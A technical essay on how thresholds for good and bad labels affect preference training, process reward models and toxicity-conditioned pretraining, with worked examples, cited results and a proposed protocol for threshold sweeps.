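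KTO can work with a very uneven split between desirable and undesirable answers. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable answers and set λ_D to 13.3, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the data. But they removed the answers at random, so the remaining ones were no better on average. The result is therefore weak evidence of how KTO handles a split made uneven by a strict threshold.

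The shape of the KTO loss also affects what labelling errors do. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when an answer is at the reference point and 0.018 when β(r − z) reaches 4 in either direction. If an answer labelled desirable has a very low reward under the model, KTO barely updates on it, whereas the hard Bradley–Terry loss gives it a weight of 0.98 at the same distance. This protects the model from glaring labelling errors, but KTO may also neglect examples that are merely hard to learn. There is no protection at the start of training, when every answer is at the reference point, or later for borderline answers whose rewards stay near it.

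The paper also includes a rare comparison of control tokens and preference losses. On models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as fine-tuning with a token marking answers as good or bad, though the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. KTO matched or beat DPO. For these tests, the team assumed that the winner of each pair was desirable and the loser undesirable, which it describes as naive.

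### Good answers that merely lost

A preference label records only which of two answers won. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that a judge scores 9 and 8 out of 10. An ideal DPO learner trained only on this pair would never produce the answer scored 8, even though it may be excellent. A poor answer can also win, and one scored 1 that beats a 0 gets the same label as one scored 9 that beats a 0.

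Their remedy combines DPO with conditioning on a score. Each pair of answers becomes two training pairs, and in each the preferred answer is the one whose score matches the score requested in the prompt. If the answers scored 9 and 8, for example, the 8 wins when the prompt asks for an 8. At generation, the user asks for a 10. The team used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores from GPT-4, and tested the models on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges how often their answers beat those of a reference model. The figures are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

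| Training | Qwen2, 7B parameters | Gemma 2, 9B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 20.9% | 49.2% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 21.5% | 50.7% |
| DPO on the doubled pairs | 31.2% | 59.3% |
| DPO on doubled pairs from half the prompts | 29.6% | 53.1% |

The last row shows that the gain doesn't come only from having twice as many pairs. Ordinary DPO made rejected answers with scores of 5 or more much less probable. The new method, which was designed to reduce this problem, lowered their probability much less. The average score on six academic tests was within one point of ordinary DPO's, and slightly lower for one model. The largest gains were on tests judged by language models, and a language model also supplied the training scores, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences the models share.

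The Qwen model had a win rate of 31.2% when asked for a 10, 28.7% for an 8 and 25.6% for a 6, so it had learned something about the scale. But the experiment doesn't show that the model needed ten levels. Every pair supplies one better and one worse answer, and the team did not try the same doubling with only two tokens, one for good and one for bad.

Another of their results suggests that much of the discarded detail can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with ordinary DPO on the winner-and-loser labels, used its implicit rewards to score the same answers, and then applied the doubling method with those scores. The win rate was 32.6%, slightly higher than with GPT-4's scores. A model trained on many binary comparisons can infer how much better one answer is than another because answers that share a feature win some comparisons and lose others.

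### Steps in a chain of reasoning

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics. Paying people to check every step is expensive, so developers commonly have a language model continue the solution from each step several times and count how many continuations reach the right final answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual ways to turn that count into a label. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, while the hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, which is the most lenient threshold possible.

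Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group report the main experiment on where to place this cut in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They collected 3 million examples, with eight continuations from each step, and trained reward models with cuts from 1/8 to 7/8. They tested the models on choosing the best of eight solutions and on finding the first wrong step in a solution (the ProcessBench benchmark). Performance on both tests fell as the cut rose, and labelling a step good if at least one continuation succeeded worked best. The paper gives these results only in a plot, so the size of each change is hard to judge.

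This is surprising at first, because one success in eight could easily be luck. But the success rate measures how likely the model is to solve the problem, while the label is meant to indicate whether the step is correct. A correct step in a very hard problem may lead to the right answer only 30% of the time. The table shows how often a step would get the good label under two thresholds, if the continuations are independent.

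| True success rate after the step | Good if any of 8 succeed | Good if at least 4 of 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 94% | 19% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 99.96% |

The stricter cut rejects four-fifths of sound steps from which the model succeeds 30% of the time. The lenient cut accepts nearly all of them, but it also accepts a third of wrong steps from which the model recovers 5% of the time. Which cut is better depends on how many steps of each kind the data contains.

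Other results from the Qwen team suggest that rejecting sound steps was the bigger problem. On olympiad problems, a reward model trained with the most lenient threshold accepted 41% of fully correct solutions, compared with 87% for one trained on human labels. A stricter threshold would have labelled even more sound steps wrong, and no threshold makes a success rate a good measure of correctness. Over all of ProcessBench, the continuation labels gave an average F1 of 40.1, a language model's direct judgements of the same steps gave 46.5, and human labels gave 56.5 with less than a third as many examples.

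Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on the unfiltered data. The team then kept only the solutions for which the continuation labels and a language model agreed on where the first error was. This halved the data, and hard labels did substantially better than soft ones on both tests. After this filtering, a step labeled good was usually correct, but its soft label might still be 3/8, and training on that value teaches the reward model to score correct steps too low. The soft labels were also noisy because each came from only eight continuations. The loss function may also have contributed, because in its initial trials the team trained on soft labels with squared error and on hard labels with cross-entropy.

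A hard label on a preference pair discards useful information, because the reward model should also learn how strong the preference is. A reasoning step, however, is either right or wrong, and its success rate is only evidence of which, so a hard label can remove irrelevant variation. A developer who wants to predict whether a partial solution will succeed, for instance to decide which attempts to continue, should keep the success rate. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a model with separate outputs for step correctness and the probability of success.

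### Other cuts for reasoning steps

Later papers have mostly proposed different labels instead of repeating the Qwen sweep, and they don't agree. *MM-PRM* (2025) defends soft labels, arguing that a hard cut misrepresents sound steps in difficult problems. That objection is strongest against a high cut and weakest against the any-success rule, and a soft label of 0.1 also misrepresents a sound step. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) also uses soft labels and argues that uncertain estimates near 0.5 naturally have less influence. But a rate of 0.5 isn't necessarily uncertain, since 500 successes in 1,000 attempts would establish it very precisely.

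*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead treats the label as a count, such as three successes in eight continuations. If every step has the same number of continuations and the model predicts only a success rate, training on counts has the same optimum as training on the soft label. Counts can help if the number of continuations varies between steps, or if the model also learns to estimate how reliable its prediction is.

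*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that, under the any-success rule, "good" labels are least reliable for steps with the lowest success rates. The rule gives the same label to a step with one success in eight and a step with eight in eight. If all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, the first has a 2% chance of a true rate of at least one half, and the second has a 99.8% chance. This doesn't contradict the Qwen result, because the paper defines a reliable step by its success rate, not by its correctness. A developer could apply both findings by keeping the lenient threshold but leaving out steps labelled good that had very few successes, rather than relabelling them bad.

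*GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps are wrong even though some continuations from them succeed. It divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it and applies the threshold to that ratio. A step that lowers the rate from 6/8 to 2/8 has a ratio of one-third and can get a bad label, although the any-success rule would accept it. This ratio is similar to the advantage in robotics. It is noisy when there are few continuations. If the true success rate is one half both before and after a step, and each rate is estimated from eight continuations, a threshold of exactly 1 would reject the step about 40% of the time by chance.

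### From the labels to the final model

A reward model's errors affect the language model through the scores it assigns. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, ideal training multiplies the probability of an answer with score r by exp(r/β), so the gap between two answers' scores determines how much their relative odds change. Suppose β = 1 and two answers, A and B, are equally common before training. If 60% of raters prefer A and the reward model has learned the correct gap of 0.41, the final model produces A 60% of the time. With the gap of 1.34 learned from majority votes of ten, it produces A 79% of the time. If 90% of raters prefer A, the final model produces B 10% of the time with the correct gap, but only about once in 7,000 answers with the majority-vote gap.

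A larger β can undo much of this. At β = 3.3, the majority-vote gaps would give A 60% and 94% of the answers, close to the raters' own preferences. Developers who tune β by testing the final model may therefore correct for exaggerated gaps without knowing it, but no value of β can correct gaps that are too wide for some kinds of answer and right for others. At a lower β of 0.1, which Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend as a default for KTO, even the correct gap of 0.41 would make A 58 times as common as B under the KL-penalty formula.

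There is less evidence from complete training runs. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) concludes that the margin used for the reward model also affects the final model. But when Wang and colleagues trained language models with DPO versions of the ordinary, margin and scaled losses, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests. These scores are too close to distinguish. The training method had a much larger effect. With the same reward model, PPO reached 58.6 and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 85.0.

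In reasoning tasks, the final model may learn to reach right answers by wrong steps. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with labels from sampled continuations, found the error in only 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels and 53.9% for one trained on the Qwen team's filtered data. A language model rewarded by the Math-Shepherd model would usually earn high scores for flawed reasoning that reached the right answer.

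Mislabelling sound steps does a different kind of harm. A common way to score a solution is to multiply the scores of its steps. Ten sound steps scored 0.95 each give 0.60, but if the reward model scores one of them 0.2 because similar steps in hard problems were mislabelled, the product falls to 0.13. A solution with ten mediocre steps scored 0.9 each would beat it with 0.35. Selection would then favour routine approaches over difficult ones that work. The Qwen team measured the effect of its reward models on selection and search but left their use in reinforcement learning to future work, so it is unknown how much of this harm would carry over to a model trained with them.

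## How thresholds are chosen and checked

Developers commonly choose a threshold by keeping a default of 0.5, taking the value with the highest F1 on labelled examples, labelling a fixed percentage of the text bad, weighing the harm of false positives against that of false negatives, or training small models with several thresholds and comparing them. The table applies the first four methods to the invented corpus from the calibration example, in which 230 of 10,000 sentences are toxic and the scorer overstates toxicity.

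| Rule | Cut on the original score | Sentences labelled bad | Toxic sentences among them | Toxic sentences labelled good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on the original scores | 0.5 | 400 | 180 | 50 |
| 0.5 on recalibrated scores | 0.9 | 125 | 100 | 130 |
| Highest F1 | 0.5 | 400 | 180 | 50 |
| Worst 2.5% of sentences | 0.7 | 250 | 135 | 95 |
| Missing toxic text is 50 times worse | 0.1 | 1,000 | 212 | 18 |

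### Defaults, F1 and percentiles

If the scorer is calibrated, a cut at 0.5 makes the fewest mistakes because it gives every text its more likely label. Without calibration, this isn't guaranteed. On the original scores here, the cut mislabels 270 sentences (220 harmless ones as bad and 50 toxic ones as good), while labelling every sentence good would mislabel only 230. Minimizing mistakes is also a poor goal when toxic text is rare. After recalibration, the cut mislabels only 155 sentences, but it misses more than half of the toxic sentences.

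F1 doesn't count harmless sentences that are correctly left unflagged, so a large harmless majority can't inflate it. It equals twice the number of toxic sentences caught, divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number that are toxic. Flagging one more sentence with toxicity probability p adds 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best cut is therefore half the best achievable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this result. In the invented corpus the best F1 is 0.571, so the cut falls at a recalibrated probability of 0.286.

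This rule makes the trade-off between the two kinds of error depend on the scorer's quality. A threshold of 0.286 makes sense if missing a toxic sentence is 2.5 times as bad as mislabelling a harmless one. With a better scorer that has an F1 of 0.9, the rule would imply a ratio of 1.2, even though the developer's priorities had not changed. The threshold also depends on the other texts in the sample. Lipton and colleagues describe an example with a probability of 0.1, which gets a positive label if it is the highest in its batch but not if the others are all at 0.5. If a scorer gives every text the same score, flagging all of them maximizes F1, so conditional training would put the bad token on the entire corpus.

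Rathi and Radford's default threshold for their medical filters was the one with the highest F1 on held-out web pages, which they chose to balance precision and recall fairly when comparing methods. They did not treat this threshold as the best one for the trained model, and they varied it in separate experiments.

A percentile threshold avoids errors in the scorer's scale, but it selects the same share of text however much of the corpus is toxic. The worst-scoring 2.5% of this corpus is 54% toxic, and that figure would be lower in a cleaner corpus.

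### Weighing the two errors

The cost rule starts from what each mistake costs. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly labelling benign text bad, and C_FN the cost of labelling toxic text good. If a calibrated scorer gives a text probability p of being toxic, labelling it bad has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, and labelling it good has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends the label with the lower expected cost. "Bad" costs no more than "good" when

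(1 − p) · C_FP ≤ p · C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both kinds of labelling error are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If labelling toxic text good is 50 times worse than labelling benign text bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. At that threshold, the developer is willing to mislabel 50 benign sentences to catch one more toxic one.

The rule needs calibrated scores, and *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* warns that classifier scores are often uncalibrated. In the invented corpus, a true probability of 0.02 corresponds to an original score of about 0.10. A developer who set the threshold at an original score of 0.02 would flag sentences with a true probability as low as about 0.0035, where harmless sentences outnumber toxic ones by roughly 280 to 1.

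The formula can also show how much worse one error must be than the other to justify an existing cut. If Korbak and colleagues' toxicity cut of 0.00056 were a calibrated probability, it would suit someone who considered missing a toxic sentence nearly 1,800 times as bad as mislabelling a harmless one. They did not choose the cut by weighing the two errors, so the ratio only shows how strict it is.

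### Why the costs change during training

The cost rule works well for a moderator deleting comments, because each decision has one consequence. In training, however, the harm from one mislabelled text depends on the rest of the data. A toxic sentence after the good token matters more if it is the only one than if there are already a million others. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to their filter's labels, the early errors did the most damage. C_FN therefore falls as errors accumulate, although it is a constant in the formula.

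C_FP also varies, and is far higher for the last sentence mislabelled in a dialect than for the first. Wrongly putting the bad token on 1% of the dialect's sentences does little harm, because the model still sees the other 99% after the good token. If all of them get the bad token, the model learns that good text never uses the dialect.

Two effects of model size would favour a stricter filter for a larger model. Larger models can learn more from the harmless text that remains after a strict filter, so removing some by mistake does less damage. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models could pick up a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through. They point out another gap between labels and harm, which is that some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and a classifier for medical content would miss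 it.

The rule still helps narrow the search. A developer who thinks missing toxic text is 10 to 200 times worse than mislabelling harmless text can start with thresholds between 0.09 and 0.005 on calibrated scores, then choose among them by training models.

### How little a validation score can settle

Even for plain classification, labelled examples may not determine the best threshold. In the invented corpus, thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give F1 scores of 0.571, 0.563 and 0.563, yet the number of flagged sentences falls from 400 to 125. A slightly different sample of labels could easily change which threshold gives the highest F1 score.

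In *StutterStigma-TR*, Dölek and Sadeghzadeh (2026) trained a classifier to recognize stigmatizing Turkish-language posts about stuttering, once with each of 20 random seeds. For each seed, they tried every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.005 and kept the one with the highest macro-F1 on 482 validation posts. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.23. They then compared each chosen threshold with a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the same 1,204 test posts.

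| Average over 20 seeds | Fixed cut of 0.5 | Cut chosen on validation posts |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 85.17% | 85.17% |
| Stigmatizing posts missed | 108.7 | 102.5 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 61.8 | 68.9 |

Searching for the best threshold did not improve the measure that the search maximized. It resulted in about six fewer missed posts but seven more false alarms. One seed reached 85.6% with a threshold of 0.085, and another reached 85.4% with a threshold of 0.78.

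The seeds also changed the classifier and the choice of validation posts, so not all of the spread comes from the selection rule. The models had become very confident in their predictions, so probably few posts had middling scores, and moving the cut through that range would reclassify few of them. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh broke ties by taking the lowest cut, so the average cut of 0.36 is not evidence that cuts below 0.5 are better.

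A web corpus can be much more sensitive to the cut because it contains so much harmless text with low scores. Moving the cut from 0.1 to 0.7 in the invented corpus reduces the bad class from 1,000 sentences to 250. A developer should therefore resample the labelled examples many times, see which cuts perform best, and treat that whole range as undecided. The developer can then choose a cut within the range based on the good share or the harm errors would do.

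### Sweeps of small training runs

In principle, the best of these methods is to train a model at each threshold, because this measures what the developer cares about. But developers can rarely afford full-sized runs, and small runs can lead them to choose the wrong threshold.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing pretraining data, including different quality filters and rules for removing duplicates. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each dataset, then a one-billion-parameter model on each with settings tuned for that dataset. When the small models were trained at an ordinary learning rate, ranking the datasets by model performance gave a very different order for the small models than for the large ones. In one comparison on the small model, the web corpus DCLM beat a version with stricter thresholds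 for removing duplicates, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the result.

They explain this by approximating how one training step changes the validation loss:

Δℓ ≈ −η · (g_val · g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g is the direction in which the training data pushes the model, g_val is the corresponding direction for the validation data, and H describes how the validation loss curves. At a very small η, the first term, which measures how well the training and validation data agree, dominates. At a larger η, the curvature term can outweigh it and change which dataset looks better. When Wang and colleagues cut the small model's learning rate by a factor of 30 or more, the rank correlation with the tuned large models rose above 0.95.

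Training small models at a tiny learning rate may not suit a sweep of control-token thresholds. Wang and colleagues ranked datasets by validation loss, but a conditional model also has to generate text after the good token. A small model trained this way may write too poorly for the toxicity of its text to be informative, or may barely learn the control tokens. Tuning the learning rate at every threshold, as Korbak and colleagues did, is safer but takes more runs.

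Moderate differences in model size are less of a problem. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changes in training data generally affected small and large models alike, even when the large model used 175 times as much computing power. The effects differed in some settings where the small model was much smaller than that. A developer can check whether the threshold that worked best on a small model still does by testing it and its neighbours on a larger one.

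### When one scorer does every job

A threshold sweep can select a poor threshold if the measure used to compare the results is flawed. If the same classifier is used to label the training data, choose the threshold and evaluate the outputs, the model can learn faults that the classifier does not detect. The table shows 1,000 outputs from a hypothetical model before and after conditional training.

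| Kind of output | Scorer's verdict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | Toxic | 20 | 2 |
| Veiled insults | Not toxic | 10 | 11 |
| Harmless swearing | Toxic | 15 | 2 |
| Total toxic according to the scorer | – | 35 | 4 |
| Total toxic according to readers | – | 30 | 13 |

The scorer measures an 89% reduction in toxicity, but readers would find a 57% reduction. Nearly half of the apparent improvement comes from removing harmless swearing. Using the same scorer to compare thresholds adds to the problem, because it favours whichever threshold benefits most from these scoring errors.

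The toxicity results of Korbak and colleagues have this weakness. Part of the improvement may be real, as with the open insults in the example, but we can't tell from the scores how much.

A second scorer helps if it makes different errors from the first. Many toxicity classifiers were trained on the same Jigsaw comments, so two of them may make the same errors. A language model given a written definition of toxicity would be more independent, although it has its own biases. The developer should use the second scorer only for the final comparison, not for labelling or choosing the threshold.

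Human ratings are the best check, but measuring rare events takes many ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in toxic outputs from 1% to 0.5%, people would have to rate about 4,700 outputs from each model. It takes less work to rate most of the high-scoring outputs and a random sample of the low-scoring ones, then weight the results by how common each group is. The low-scoring sample reveals toxic text that the classifier misses. If raters find nothing toxic in a sample of 300, the true rate among low-scoring outputs is probably below 1%. Raters should not know which model wrote each text.

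Publishing the whole distribution of scores shows how they are spread, which a mean does not. A mean toxicity of 0.0011 could come from outputs that all score 0.0011, or from one output in about 900 that scores close to 1 while the rest score near zero. Korbak and colleagues also measured the most toxic end of the distribution and found that conditional training reduced it by about as much as it reduced the mean. A full distribution also lets other researchers apply a different threshold to the same outputs, though it doesn't show insults that the scorer failed to detect.

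### The cut used in evaluation

Many evaluations count an output as toxic if it scores above 0.5, and that threshold also affects the results. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect by varying the Detoxify score at which a response failed, using 318 very toxic prompts with an instruction designed to provoke the model. Its program explores a model's possible responses, starting with the most probable, and adds up their probabilities. It certifies a prompt as risky once it has proved that the model has more than a 10% chance of giving a response that fails.

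| Model | Risky prompts, cut at 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 251 | 246 | 242 | 227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 243 | 232 | 226 | 201 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245 | 241 | 238 | 230 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama's count of risky prompts falls by 42 between the most and least sensitive thresholds, with no change to the model. As Wadhwa and colleagues emphasize, the broad result is stable across thresholds, with three models risky on most prompts and one on none. Finer comparisons depend on the threshold. Llama and Qwen2.5 differ by two prompts at 0.4 and by 29 at 0.8, and Gemma has the most risky prompts at every threshold except 0.8, where Qwen2.5 has more.

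Other test settings can matter as much. In the team's main experiment, which used varied instructions and a longer search, Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 of 300 prompts. Sampling settings also changed the count, which in a rerun was 52 when the program examined the model's unmodified probabilities and 31 when the model always chose its most likely next token. Even a mathematically proven bound on toxicity applies only to toxicity as measured by Detoxify.

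Evaluation can especially overstate a model's improvement when it uses the same cut as training. A model that had perfectly learned a good token with a toxicity cut of 0.5 would produce nothing above 0.5, but it would produce slightly more outputs between 0.4 and 0.5 than before. Reporting results at several cuts would reveal this increase.

### A protocol for a conditional-training run

Suppose a developer wants to choose a toxicity cut for a large model. The developer scores every sentence once, saves the scores, and has people label a sample from each part of the score range, with extra sentences near the candidate cuts. The next step is a set of small training runs, each with three random seeds:

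| Run | Labels | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold sweep | Good share of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 98% | 18 |
| Ordinary pretraining | None | 3 |
| Shuffled labels | Half good and half bad, assigned at random | 3 |
| Rare good token | Cut at 50%, but only a tenth of good sentences get the token | 3 |

The runs with shuffled labels show the effect of adding tokens that carry no information. The rare-token runs keep the 50% cut but show the model the good token less often, so comparing them with the ordinary 50% runs shows how much this hurts performance. If the model does badly with the 5% cut but well in the rare-token runs, the scarcity of the good token is probably not the main cause of the poor result.

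All the runs should use the same documents in the same order, the same scorer, the same unit of text and the same number of training tokens. The share of sentences left without a token should also stay the same, except in the ordinary and rare-token runs. The learning rate can differ between kinds of run. For each kind, the developer should try about three values and choose the one with the lowest validation loss, so that toxicity scores don't influence the choice. With models and datasets the size of Korbak and colleagues', the 27 final runs would take roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which one modern data-centre processor could do in a few days. Tuning would multiply that several times.

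The developer then generates text from each model after the good token, after the bad token and with no token, using identical prompts and sampling settings. Some prompts should be hostile. It is also worth repeating the test with a token before every sentence, since that is how the model saw them in training. The measurements should include:

- toxicity according to the second scorer, at several evaluation cuts, with human ratings for a sample;
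- loss on ordinary held-out text after each token, and separately on harmless text that the original scorer tends to flag, such as dialect, medical writing and quoted abuse;
- variety of wording, which Korbak and colleagues found somewhat lower after conditional training;
- performance on tasks that matter for the final model.

If text generated after the bad token is hardly more toxic than text generated with no token, the threshold may still be fine for requesting clean text, but not for suppressing toxic text. If the loss on harmless text written in dialect rises sharply after the good token, the model has learned the classifier's bias, and a lower toxicity score doesn't make up for that.

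If the differences between several thresholds' results are no larger than the differences between random seeds, the developer should choose the most lenient threshold, because it moves the model least from ordinary text. The final comparison should use new prompts and human ratings that played no part in that choice. The developer should then test the chosen threshold and those closest to it at a larger size.

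The published account should give the threshold as both a score and a percentile, the share of text labeled good in each source, the classifier's exact version, the length of text it scored, and its calibration near the threshold. It should also include the results for every threshold and seed tested, with the score distributions under both tokens, so that a developer with different priorities can choose another threshold without repeating the runs.
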